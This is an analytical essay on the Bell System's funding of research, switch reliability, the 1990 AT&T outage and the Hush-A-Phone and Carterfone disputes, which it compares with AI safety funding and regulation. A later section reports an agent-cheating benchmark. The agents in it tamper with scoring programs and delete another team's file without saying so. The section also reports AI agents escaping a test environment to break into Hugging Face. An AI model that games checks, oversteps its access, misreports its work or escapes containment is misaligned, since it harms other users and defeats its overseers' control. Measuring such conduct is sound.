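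Bell also had to keep its equipment working for decades. McKay gave the California commission an example from fibre optics. Two years before his testimony, the lasers that sent light into optical cables lasted 10,000 hours on average, or about fourteen months. Researchers found that tiny defects in the crystal grew into lines that destroyed the laser, and designed a structure that prevented this. The average rose to a million hours, more than a century. Bell wanted ten million before it would use the lasers widely, because a network with thousands of parts has frequent breakdowns even if each part usually lasts a lifetime. Bell had more reason to go that far than a manufacturer that sold lasers to other companies would have had, because the Bell System made the equipment, owned it and paid for the repairs.

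The transistor is partly evidence for public funding, because the purified germanium it used came out of wartime radar research, some of it done outside Bell. Telephone subscribers didn't pay for that research directly, so the government's part is easy to miss. Watzinger and colleagues found that 58% of Bell's patents had their main use outside telecommunications, which they attribute to its war work and its commitment to basic science.

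Bell's managers said only their whole system could support such a laboratory. In 1974 William Baker, president of Bell Laboratories, argued against a break-up by telling a Senate subcommittee that it would destroy the laboratory. His prediction was too strong. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that Bell's patenting fell by about 24% after the 1984 break-up, but the number of its most important patents did not fall.

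### The answering machine

Subscribers also paid for research they weren't allowed to use. In 1900 a Danish inventor, Valdemar Poulsen, demonstrated a machine that recorded sound on steel wire with a magnet and could answer a telephone. The wire had to move very fast, which made the machine impractical. Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found a better method in the 1930s. Hickman explained in *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* that Poulsen had magnetized the wire along its length. Hickman instead magnetized a steel tape at right angles to its length. With the tape moving at only 16 inches per second, he could record frequencies up to 8,000 cycles per second, well above the range of a telephone call.

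By early 1934, Hickman had an answering machine about six feet tall in his office. For six months that year, callers to Bell Laboratories heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. AT&T didn't offer the technology to its customers for another seventeen years.

The historian Mark Clark found the explanation, along with Hickman's notebook, in the company's archives. Managers believed that people would use the telephone less if they knew a machine might be recording them. An AT&T executive wrote in 1930 that such a device "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Businessmen might worry that a recorded conversation could undermine a written contract, and people would stop discussing anything obscene or dishonest. The American Telegraphone Company, which had tried to sell Poulsen's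 machine in the United States, claimed that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business.

This fear looks silly now, because people kept using telephones after answering machines became common. But the managers had a point about privacy, since secret recording can harm the person at the other end. They never tested whether customers would accept the machine, and they had little reason to, because AT&T could keep earning money from the telephone as it was. From 1936 it also offered small businesses call forwarding to human operators at private answering services, which leased their switchboards from AT&T. Recording History's *AT&T’s Response* describes these services as reliable but expensive.

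Drawing on Clark's study, the legal scholar Wu writes in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* that AT&T ordered the Laboratories to stop all research on magnetic storage and concealed Hickman's work for more than sixty years. This account seems somewhat exaggerated, because Hickman published a technical paper on the method, and Recording History reports that Bell eventually found a small market for its tape recorders. The evidence is much stronger that AT&T refused to develop the technology for ordinary customers and tried to discourage others from doing so.

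Wu also lists fibre optics and mobile telephones among the technologies that AT&T suppressed or was slow to sell. The California record gives a less sinister explanation for at least some of the delay. In the late 1970s Bell was testing both technologies in Chicago, and its researchers were still trying to make the lasers last long enough. From outside, a careful monopoly can look much like one protecting its revenue. Patent counts are also inconclusive. Watzinger and colleagues cite a federal investigation in the 1930s that found Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions. Some of the rest may have been shelved for commercial reasons, but any laboratory with such broad interests will produce many inventions it can't use.

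Companies in competitive markets also shelve inventions, but a rival can then sell something similar. For years, however, AT&T and the FCC forbade customers to use other companies' answering machines. Magnetic tape eventually came to the United States mainly from Germany, where AT&T had no control. AT&T's control over what subscribers could connect to the network probably delayed the answering machine more than its control over Hickman's research did.

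A monopoly that pays for research can therefore decide how much of it the public gets. No AI developer could hold back a whole technology for seventeen years while its competitors are only months behind. But competitors can't easily repeat a developer's research into the faults of its own model without access to the model's parameters and training records, and they may gain nothing by trying. If the results would discourage customers, the developer has the same motive to keep quiet that AT&T had in 1934, and competition for those customers could make the motive stronger. The developer could also have a good reason to keep some results private, such as a method for making the model help with an attack. Outsiders would have trouble telling why a particular result was withheld.

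### How AI developers pay for safety research

No licence fee funds AI safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for it from sales and investors' money. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's operating loss equalled 57% of its costs, so investors were in effect paying for more than half of everything the company did, including its safety work, and they can stop when they like. Google is closer to the Bell System because it can fund research from the profits of an older business, but no regulator has set its prices to cover that research.

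The main difficulty for an AI developer would be to keep funding safety research in a year when sales disappoint, especially if nobody can yet say what the research is for. Finding the money would be easier. Adjusted for inflation, Bell Laboratories' whole budget for 1975 would be roughly $4 billion today, which OpenAI spends in a little over two weeks. Shockley's group cost roughly $8 million a year in today's money. If OpenAI gave 1% of one quarter's spending to safety research, that would be $235 million, nearly thirty times the group's annual cost. The comparison is unfair in one way, because the computing power for AI experiments costs far more than the germanium Bardeen and Brattain used. Still, a developer could pay for a great deal of safety research without adding much to its total costs.

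No safety figure for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is readily comparable to Bell's 8% for basic research. Bell's figure rests on testimony to a commission that could examine the company's projects, and even then the categories were unreliable. Bell spent about $7 million over two years on a project called "Engineering Studies of Business Communications Systems" and charged all of it to the licence fee, as if the work served the whole network. When competitors' lawyers saw the file, they found that it was mainly about features and prices for office switchboards that Western Electric was selling in competition with their clients.

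AI safety has the same problem. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces harm, but it also makes the model easier to sell to a bank. A developer could count all of that work as safety, or none of it, without lying. The usual measures each have their own weaknesses as well:

- The share of staff depends on how the company counts engineers who do safety work for part of their time.
- Published papers leave out anything the company keeps private, and a company can publish many papers cheaply.
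- The share of computing power makes safety look small next to the training of a new model, even where the safety work needs people more than chips.
- The share of spending can include salaries and computing, but it leaves out the sales a company gives up when it delays a release.

A percentage from any of these sources would be useful mainly for tracking one company over time, if the company kept its definitions the same. To compare two developers, someone would need access to both sets of accounts, as the California staff had for one telephone company.

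AI developers also mostly lack the incentive that Bell had from owning long-lived equipment. Bell expected to keep repairing a bad switch for decades, while an AI developer may replace a model within months and usually doesn't pay for the harm the model does to outsiders. Some safety research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model, could stay useful through many generations of models, but competitors would benefit too if the developer published it. Bell worried less about this because other companies could do little with a better switch unless they ran a telephone network.

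### The new Bell Laboratories

Technology companies have begun to describe their own projects as successors to Bell Laboratories. Quartz reported on several in late 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank were backing a research company called Episteme. Periodic Labs had raised more than $300 million to build AI systems that run physical experiments, and had hired more than twenty researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Jeff Bezos led a $106 million investment in Profluent, which uses AI to design proteins. The Trump administration announced the Genesis Mission, a plan to connect the national laboratories for AI-assisted research, while proposing to cut federal research spending by 22%.

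Almost all of this is research done with AI, such as finding drugs and new materials. It could be valuable, but it is little evidence of whether anyone will pay for long-horizon research on making AI safe. It also depends on investors who expect AI to speed up discovery. Quartz doubts that many of the projects would exist without that expectation, which had little proven record to support it at the time. Bell Laboratories didn't need optimistic backers, because subscribers paid the licence fee regardless of what anyone expected from semiconductors.

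Quartz blames the decline of corporate research on managers who wanted every division to show an immediate profit. Basic research fell from 30% of business research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. The most important change for Bell, which this explanation leaves out, was that after 1984 AT&T no longer owned the local companies whose subscribers had paid the fee. To recreate Bell Laboratories in full, a company would need customers who couldn't refuse to pay for it, and those customers would have no more say than Bell's did over which inventions they could use.

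## Telephone reliability standards and the 1990 network failure

The Bell System's captive customers also paid for some of the most reliable computers of their day. The No. 1 electronic switching system, which entered service in 1965, was a computer that connected calls for up to 65,000 telephone lines. *No. 1 ESS Maintenance Plan* (Downing, Nowak and Tuomenoksa, 1964) gave its targets as at most two hours out of service in a forty-year working life and at most 0.02% of calls handled incorrectly.

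### Two hours in forty years

Forty years contain 350,640 hours, so the switch could be out of service for this share of the time:

**2 ÷ 350,640 = 5.7 × 10⁻⁶**

Bell's older electromechanical exchanges had set a standard of three minutes of downtime a year, which was hard to meet with a computer-controlled switch. An older exchange had several control units working side by side, so if one failed, the exchange handled fewer calls but kept running. The new switch had a single central processor, and every line would go dead if that processor stopped. Bell's engineers therefore duplicated the processor and every other unit the exchange needed to run.

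The main part of the processor, the central control, contained 13,500 transistors and 225,000 soldered connections. Downing and colleagues gave it about one of the two hours and assumed that a repair would take two hours. Suppose that each central control fails once every 1,200 hours, or about every seven weeks. It is then out of service for 1/600 of the time, which for a single unit would add up to 584 hours over forty years. If two units fail independently, both are down together for only 1/600 of 1/600 of the time:

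**350,640 × (2 ÷ 1,200)² ≈ 0.97 hours**

This matches the conclusion of Downing and colleagues that a pair of such units would just meet the one-hour allowance, even though each unit alone was rather unreliable. But the result depends heavily on the failure rate, and nobody had much experience with these transistors. Under the more pessimistic of the article's two estimates, each unit would fail every 360 hours and the pair would be down for nearly 11 hours.

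The calculation also assumes that the two units fail independently. That is reasonable for a burnt-out transistor, but not for a mistake in a program that both units run.

A spare processor is useful only if something detects the fault quickly. Toy (1978), in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*, describes how telephone switches did this. Two processors carried out the same instructions in step, and circuits compared their results every 5.5 microseconds. If the results differed, a program identified the faulty processor and took it out of service, usually within a few milliseconds. If the damage was too severe for that, a timer ran out and other circuits tried one combination of processor and memory after another. Each combination had to complete a test program that had only one correct path.

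Technicians then had to repair the faulty unit before the other one failed too. During an early trial in Morris, Illinois, engineers deliberately introduced more than 50,000 faults and recorded the symptoms of each. This gave technicians a kind of dictionary where they could look up symptoms and find the few circuit boards that might be causing them.

Designers devoted about half of the software in telephone switches to detecting and correcting errors, according to Kuhn's *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997).

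Before the engineers had much experience in the field, they usually blamed downtime on hardware. By 1978, they knew that the processor's downtime had four main causes:

| Cause | Share of processor downtime |
|---|---|
| Failure to detect a fault or work around it | 35% |
| Mistakes by staff, including poor manuals | 30% |
| Hardware faults | 20% |
| Software faults | 15% |

The largest share came from weaknesses in the recovery system. Toy calls recovery the most complex and difficult function of the switch, because a damaged machine can be in so many states.

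The No. 1 switch had many outages in its first years. Bell's later No. 4 switch, which handled long-distance calls, also missed the two-hour target. In *Performance Objectives and Service Experience*, Davis and Giloth (1981) reported that its downtime in early 1980 was equivalent to 9.9 hours in forty years. Nearly two-thirds of this downtime came from causes such as software faults and staff mistakes, which Bell's reliability model could not represent directly. Bell was reviewing the target, and Davis and Giloth wrote that it was not technically or economically feasible to find and fix every software problem in such a large system.

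Customers noticed less of this downtime than the figure suggests. More than 55% of it fell between midnight and eight in the morning, when Bell scheduled its riskiest maintenance. The No. 4 switch cut off 0.18 calls per 10,000, against an allowance of 1.25. The two-hour figure is therefore good evidence of how seriously Bell took reliability, but it doesn't accurately describe how its switches performed.

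### Why a regulated monopoly might build this way

The simplest explanation is that Bell owned its switches, as it did its lasers, and would pay for every repair itself, so a more expensive switch could save it money over forty years. According to Toy, the processor was also only a small part of the cost of a large exchange, which made it easier to treat its cost as secondary.

Price control provided another reason. Under rate-of-return regulation, Bell could earn a percentage on its invested capital but nothing extra on wages. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out what a profit-maximizing monopoly would do under such a rule and applied the result to the telephone and telegraph industry. If r is the return that investors require and s is the return that the regulator permits, an ordinary firm buys capital until the last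 dollar of it brings in r dollars a year. In the standard version of the model, the regulated firm continues until the last dollar brings in only

**r − λ(s − r) ÷ (1 − λ)**

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm's profit would rise if the regulator allowed it one more dollar. When s is larger than r, the expression is smaller than r, so the firm buys capital that doesn't cover its own cost. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect.

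Suppose a telephone company could reach the same reliability with either a $1 million spare processor that lasts twenty years or additional repair staff who cost $80,000 a year. If investors require a 6% return, the processor costs the equivalent of about $87,000 a year, so the staff are cheaper. But if the regulator permits a 7% return on capital, the company gains $10,000 in the first year from the processor and nothing from the staff. It would choose the processor, and its customers would pay more than necessary.

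Bell's duplicated switches look like an example of this. Bell could earn a return even on the error-checking software, because it was part of the price of Western Electric's equipment. Averch and Johnson considered such spending inefficient, and added that the same incentive could lead a firm to enter other regulated markets at a loss and drive out competitors. Some of the extra spending on equipment may still have given customers useful protection.

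The Averch–Johnson effect may explain some extra equipment, but it's hard to tell how much, and the effect isn't needed to explain the basic design. An exchange with one central control would have been down for hundreds of hours, so even a company with no interest in increasing its rate base would probably have bought a second control. Bell's engineers were also under pressure to keep costs down. In the same 1964 journal issue, Keister, Ketchledge and Vaughan wrote that the new switch had to compete economically with existing ones, and that its designers chose cheap relays over electronics where relays were fast enough.

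A monopoly can also choose the wrong level of quality, as Spence explained in a 1975 article in *The Bell Journal of Economics*. A company that charges everyone the same price can raise that price only as far as its least committed customer will accept. It therefore bases decisions about quality on what an improvement is worth to that customer, even though the benefit to society depends on what the improvement is worth to all customers.

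A hypothetical telephone company has three customers: a hospital, a shop and a household that is close to giving up its telephone. Making the service more reliable would cost $9 a month in total.

| Value of the improvement, $ a month | Hospital | Shop | Household | Total value | Extra revenue | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The household cares little | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 3 | Doesn't make it |
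| The household cares a lot | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 | Makes it |

In the first case, the company can add only $1 to each bill without losing the household, so it rejects an improvement worth $15. In the second, it can add $4 to each bill, so it spends $9 on an improvement worth $6. The hospital and the shop are worse off, but they need their telephones too much to leave.

A regulator who wanted to correct this would have to know the average value of reliability to all customers, which prices don't reveal. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation may have some advantages here. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) clarified that this kind of regulation raises quality if better products need relatively more capital, and lowers it if worse products do. A spare processor meets the condition for higher quality, but AI safety work that consists mostly of staff time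 and delay doesn't.

### The New York breakdown of 1969 and 1970

New York Telephone is a serious counterexample to the idea that a protected telephone company will overinvest. In 1968 the company, one of the largest in the Bell System, expected the economy to slow and limited maintenance and capital spending. Business boomed instead, especially in midtown Manhattan and on Wall Street, and callers got static, false busy signals or silence.

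Time magazine reported that the advertising agency Benton & Bowles had moved into an area served by PLaza 8, the first of the city's three fully computerized exchanges. The exchange could not handle the agency's 10,000 calls a day, and a major advertiser whose account was up for bids couldn't reach the agency for nearly two days. After five weeks of trouble, Benton & Bowles ran a full-page newspaper advertisement listing the 801 employees nobody had been able to call.

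PLaza 8 was probably a No. 1 electronic switch, since that was Bell's design for large city exchanges. It could have met the two-hour target throughout this period, because an overloaded switch is still in service. Bell's standard measured machine failures precisely, but managers could not use it to detect a shortage of machines.

The Averch–Johnson effect predicts too much capital investment, so it can't explain the decision to hold back capital spending. Managers may have made a bad forecast. Interest rates were also rising in the late 1960s, and if the permitted return no longer exceeded what investors required, the company would have lost its incentive to build. Whatever the reason, Benton & Bowles could not switch to another telephone company.

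Public pressure eventually worked, but only after service had broken down. New York City's consumer affairs commissioner demanded a $100 million refund for subscribers, and regulators in neighbouring Massachusetts, where service had also deteriorated, postponed an 11% rate increase. New York Telephone planned to raise maintenance spending from $293 million to $343 million a year. *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* gives the same two causes, unforeseen demand and reduced maintenance, and says that Bell fixed the problems but left millions of people bitter.

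### The failure of 15 January 1990

By 1990 AT&T had lost its local companies in the break-up, but it still carried about 70% of long-distance calls. Its network had 114 of the No. 4 switches. In December 1989, AT&T installed new software on all of them to speed up the messages that switches exchange when they set up calls. A month later the network failed. AT&T's director of technology development, Larry Seese, explained the failure in a trade magazine, and Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, reproduced the explanation:

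1. Equipment connected to a switch in New York developed a fault. The switch stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and it sent the other switches a message that it was congested.
2. The New York switch recovered and began sending calls again. The old software would have sent a separate message to announce the recovery, and the other switches would have checked it. To save time, the new software treated the first call from New York as proof that the switch was working.
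3. A second switch received this call and began to update its records. Another call from New York arrived before the update had finished. The program mishandled it and tried to carry out a meaningless instruction, so the second switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.
4. The second switch reset itself and began sending calls. These reached other switches while they were updating their own records, and those switches shut down in the same way.

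The mistake was in a single line of the recovery software. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, it involved a "break" command in the C programming language. A programmer can easily expect this command to end one small step, but in this position it makes the computer leave a whole block of instructions. AT&T tested the software thoroughly before installing it but missed the error, which mattered only if two messages arrived very close together.

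The first signs of the failure appeared at 2:25 p.m., when a giant map in AT&T's operations centre began to light up, according to *Ghost in The Machine* (1990). Engineers stabilized the network by reducing the number of messages between switches, and service was back to normal at 11:30 p.m. *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) reported that about half of all calls on the network had failed.

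The usual estimate is that the failure blocked more than 50 million calls, but later accounts differ, and BTW Media found no audited total. AT&T handled about 80 million calls on a normal business day, and the failure happened on a public holiday, so the 50 million must include many repeated attempts by the same callers.

If half the calls failed for nine hours, the average switch lost the equivalent of four and a half hours of service, more than twice the downtime Bell's target allowed over forty years.

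Neither the duplicate processors nor the other 113 switches gave any protection, because they all ran the same faulty program. A network of identical switches is cheaper to build and maintain, but one mistake can stop all of them at once. Bell had known about this risk. In 1981 Davis and Giloth described rules that limited how quickly new software could spread, so that engineers could first see how it worked in a few exchanges. They expected a major new version to take about a year to reach every exchange. The 1989 update was probably smaller than a major version, but it had reached all 114 switches by mid-December.

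AT&T's main competitors, MCI and US Sprint, used the same new technology for signalling between switches but reported no problems that day. The Pacific Stock Exchange, which had designed its trading network to switch to another carrier, saw little interruption. Customers could reach MCI or US Sprint by dialling a five-digit code before the number, but AT&T's operators refused to give callers the codes, saying it was against company policy to provide information about a competitor. The break-up had thus given the country a backup network, but it had also given AT&T, which customers normally called for help, a reason not to tell them about it.

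Separate companies can still depend on the same software. In the summer of 1991, local telephone networks failed in California, Pennsylvania and elsewhere. Time reported that the networks used signalling equipment from the same manufacturer, DSC Communications, which admitted that flaws in its software had caused the failures. Similarly, a hundred AI applications could all fail together if they depend on the same model, even in what looks like a competitive market.

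### Reliability after the break-up

In September 1991, AT&T lost power at a switching centre in Lower Manhattan. Its generators failed to start, and the centre ran on a battery that could last about six hours. Operators didn't notice the alarms for most of the day. When the battery ran out, the failure cut off long-distance lines and stranded passengers at New York's airports, because air traffic controllers depended on telephone links for their radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reported that officials blamed "cutthroat phone competition and reduced regulation".

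That explanation may be partly right, since competition gives a company a reason to save money on staff. But Bell had the same kind of failure when it was a monopoly, and staff mistakes caused 30% of processor downtime in the 1970s. A stronger criticism is that competing companies had little reason to help each other in an emergency. One analyst told the newspaper that AT&T did not want to make its competitors' networks more reliable by backing them up.

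The FCC responded by requiring telephone companies, from 1992, to notify it of any outage that affected more than 30,000 customers. Each report gave the outage's location, time, length and apparent cause, and the number of customers affected.

Kuhn, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), analysed the reports from April 1992 to March 1994, eight to ten years after the break-up. He multiplied the length of each outage by the number of customers affected. A 20-minute outage for 10,000 customers counted as 200,000 customer-minutes.

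| Cause | Outages | Customer-minutes, millions | Share of downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads | 18 | 7,527 | 44% |
| Storms, floods and other natural causes | 32 | 3,124 | 18% |
| Mistakes by outsiders, such as cut cables | 73 | 2,416 | 14% |
| Mistakes by telephone company staff | 77 | 2,349 | 14% |
| Hardware faults | 56 | 1,211 | 7% |
| Software faults | 44 | 356 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 111 | 1% |

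Software caused 14% of the outages but only 2% of the downtime, because staff could often end a failure by restarting the switch. Kuhn credited the error-checking software, the network's many alternative routes, and the operators who watched the switches around the clock.

Overloads caused the most downtime. Kuhn treated them as a deliberate trade-off, since a company can nearly always prevent them by paying for more capacity. While it was a monopoly, New York Telephone had misjudged this trade-off. The figure for overloads' share of downtime is probably somewhat too high, because the reports counted everyone served by an overloaded exchange, including people who weren't trying to make a call.

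Kuhn also reported that the network's average availability was above 99.999%, or less than about five minutes of downtime a year. He didn't show how he calculated this, and his table suggests a lower figure. The outages in the table total 17.1 billion customer-minutes over two years. If all of the roughly 260 million people in the United States had been customers, that would be 33 minutes per person a year, or about 99.994% availability. Excluding overloads, it would still be 18 minutes. Hardware and software faults together account for only three minutes, so Kuhn's figure may describe the equipment rather than the whole service.

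Even 33 minutes of downtime a year is very good. Bellcore, the research company that served the regional telephone companies after the break-up, had an objective of 99.93% availability for local networks, which allows about six hours a year. Several companies ran the network in 1992 and it worked well, so the claim that reliability needed one company to own the whole network looks weak.

Kuhn's study suggests that reliability can survive the end of a monopoly, but it doesn't establish that competing companies would have built such a reliable network from the beginning. The reporting rule began after the break-up, so there are no matching figures for the monopoly years. Most households still had only one local telephone company, and a regulator still supervised it. The companies had also inherited switches and working practices that Bell developed when it had no competitors.

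Studies of later price regulation also give mixed results. In the 1990s many state commissions replaced rate-of-return regulation with incentive plans, such as price caps. A company under a price cap keeps whatever it saves, which rewards efficiency but also gives it a reason to let quality fall. Ai, Martinez and Sappington's *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (2004) covers the years from 1991 to 2002. Under the incentive plans, companies installed new lines faster, received fewer reports of trouble and had more satisfied customers, but they also missed more installation appointments and took longer to fix reported problems. An earlier review, Sappington's *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (2003), also found that some kinds of quality rose and others fell. Neither study helps much in predicting rare disasters, but both are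 evidence against the fear that quality collapses once a company stops earning a guaranteed return on its equipment.

### What counts as a failure in AI

AI developers have no agreed reliability target like Bell's two hours of downtime in forty years. Bell could count failed calls because a call either goes through or it doesn't. Failures by AI agents can be harder to count, because an agent can complete a task in a way that nobody wanted, and discovering this may take some effort.

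One attempt to measure this is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

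| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, also lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. Moonshot seems to be much further behind the leaders on this test than in general ability, where the gap may be only two or three months.

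All of these companies face strong competition, so competition alone can't explain the large difference. Two Google models also differ widely, which suggests that decisions about individual models can matter more than a company's market position. Customers don't want agents that only pretend to finish their work, so cheating should be one of the easier faults for a market to correct. But customers can't avoid such agents unless somebody measures the cheating, and InternetUA notes that most public safety data comes from the developers themselves.

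Even the best result, 0.8% or one run in 125, is far from Bell's standard of one mishandled call in 5,000. This comparison may overstate the gap, because test scenarios can give an agent more opportunities to cheat than everyday work does. Other testers also define and detect cheating differently. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes beyond the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule, and it treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST warns that its counts reflect what its detection tool found rather than a model's true behaviour. A regulator would have to choose one of these definitions before setting a limit.

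Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", such as the loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious property damage and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, without undue delay.

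These rules are a weaker source of evidence than the telephone rule. A telephone company had only to count the customers affected, while an AI developer has to judge whether an incident was serious enough to report. California also exempts the reports from public records requests and plans to publish only anonymous annual summaries, so an outside researcher could not repeat Kuhn's analysis for AI incidents. Bell went further than either rule in its own records, analysing every failure that affected service on a No. 4 switch at a time when the average exchange had 1.4 of them a month. It used the results to decide what to improve next.

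AI agents can also cause trouble outside the company that runs them. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly could take months to report an inconspicuous one without missing the deadline. AT&T could not have overlooked its 1990 failure for that long, because millions of its customers were trying to make calls.

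## Hush-A-Phone, Carterfone and safety claims against rivals

For decades, AT&T used its responsibility for keeping the network working to justify keeping other companies' equipment off its lines. Its tariffs, the published prices and rules it filed with the FCC, banned foreign attachments, meaning any device "not furnished by the telephone company". If a customer connected one anyway, the company could remove it or cut off service. The ban covered office switchboards and answering machines, and AT&T also applied it to a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece.

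### What could go wrong on a telephone line

The National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, a chapter of a 1970 report to the FCC, details the technical reasons for the rule.

Repair workers handled telephone wires with bare hands because the wires were too thin and closely packed for rubber gloves. One cable could hold 2,700 pairs of wires. A badly made device could let household current into a line. The protectors on the line usually didn't react to 110 volts, so the current could kill a worker repairing another customer's telephone.

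Long-distance systems sent many calls through the same amplifiers, so one customer's excess signal power could add hiss or scraps of conversation to everyone else's calls, and enough of it could shut down the whole system. People who were only talking had no reason to exceed the power limit, but a company sending computer data did, because a stronger signal meant fewer errors in its own data while other customers got the noise.

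Switches also controlled long-distance calls with a tone of 2,600 cycles per second, within the range of the human voice. A device that produced a similar tone by mistake could disconnect a call or cause a billing error. The two wires of each line had to stay electrically balanced, or the line would pick up interference and disturb others in the same cable.

AT&T also argued that if customers supplied some of the equipment, no single company would be responsible for making the whole system work. The makers of that equipment, it said, would also resist any network improvement that made their products obsolete. Johnson (1968) summarized these arguments for the FCC in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*. The worry about responsibility is reasonable, since two companies can easily blame each other for a dead line.

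### A cup on the mouthpiece

The Hush-A-Phone, which had no electrical parts, snapped onto the telephone and enclosed the speaker's mouth so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and customers had put more than 125,000 into use. Some distributors stopped selling it after the telephone companies told sellers and users that telephone tariffs prohibited it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948.

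The FCC took seven years to decide, four of them after the final arguments, and then ruled for AT&T. Bazelon (1956) reviewed the evidence in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, the appeal ruling that reversed this decision. AT&T had claimed that the clumsy device would cause people to leave their telephones off the hook more often, but even the FCC found this "largely conjectural" and relied on sound quality instead. When a speaker pressed the cup to the face for maximum privacy, the listener heard a somewhat distorted voice that was up to 13 decibels weaker, or about a twentieth of the power.

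AT&T argued that the Hush-A-Phone harmed the public because anybody in the country might get a call from someone using it. History of Computer Communications quotes the company as saying, "they are going to get a lousy telephone call. That's harm."

The court pointed out that a speaker could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T had suggested as the proper way to get privacy. Either way, only the two people on the call would notice. The court held that subscribers had a right to use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". That test would allow a customer to accept a worse call in exchange for privacy, but not to expose a repair worker to 110 volts.

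In a footnote, Bazelon also criticized the procedure, which let the telephone companies sell a new device until the FCC ordered them to stop but made a competitor wait for the FCC's permission. He wrote that this "seems inherently unfair", and more so when the FCC was slow. The FCC had also refused to count the Hush-A-Phone's ability to keep out background noise as an advantage, reasoning that customers could get a switch for that purpose from the telephone company.

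### Carterfone

AT&T interpreted the ruling narrowly. Its 1957 tariff let customers use harmless devices for their own convenience but still prohibited direct electrical connections and anything that linked a telephone line to another communications system. The FCC let the tariff take effect without ruling on whether it was lawful.

Thomas Carter, who ran a small electronics company in Dallas, began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It connected a telephone caller with someone on a mobile radio, without any wire between the two systems. An operator at the radio base station put the telephone handset in a cradle. When the caller spoke, a circuit in the cradle switched on the radio transmitter, and when the caller stopped, the radio went back to receiving. Carter had sold about 3,500 Carterfones by the end of 1966, although the telephone companies were warning customers that they could lose their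 service.

Carter sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court sent the question of the tariff to the FCC. The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone met a need and did no material harm. But the examiner feared that other devices might damage the network, and so wanted to keep the general ban. The examiner also excused AT&T's past conduct because the company hadn't known that the Carterfone was harmless.

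In June 1968 the FCC went further, striking down the whole rule. Johnson, the commissioner who wrote the decision, considered what AT&T had known irrelevant, because the company had banned the device regardless of its effects. The rule was also discriminatory, since the telephone companies could use their own similar connecting equipment. As for divided responsibility, AT&T hadn't shown that it needed to ban harmless devices to run the network. Johnson compared the telephone system to a space probe, whose parts can come from many suppliers.

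The FCC let telephone companies ban harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards. If the companies later improved the network, owners of incompatible equipment would have to rebuild it or stop using it. The Supreme Court of California later interpreted the decision as setting a fairly high burden of proof, under which a company had to show that a device harmed the network or probably would, not merely that it could.

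### The protective devices

AT&T responded with new tariffs that let customers connect their own equipment, but only through a device, supplied by the telephone company, that blocked dangerous voltages and limited signal strength. The telephone company also had to supply the unit that sent the dialling signals. The FCC accepted these terms in *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), with Johnson dissenting. According to a later FCC order, opponents objected that AT&T was again assuming harm in advance by prohibiting all customer-supplied signalling units, whether or not they were dangerous.

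Bell's own telephones didn't need the device, but a customer who bought a competitor's telephone also had to pay the telephone company for one. The companies said they charged only what the devices cost them. Even if that was true, the charge made every competing product more expensive without affecting the price of Bell's equipment.

*The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*, from History of Computer Communications, reports that nearly a hundred kinds of protective device existed by 1974 and that customers were using 1.16 million of them by July 1978.

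### What the Academy found

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether AT&T's restrictions on connecting outside equipment were necessary. The Academy's panel had a chairman and fourteen members, among them a vice president of Bell Laboratories and an assistant vice president of AT&T. Others came from companies that wanted to connect equipment, such as Xerox and the computer maker Univac.

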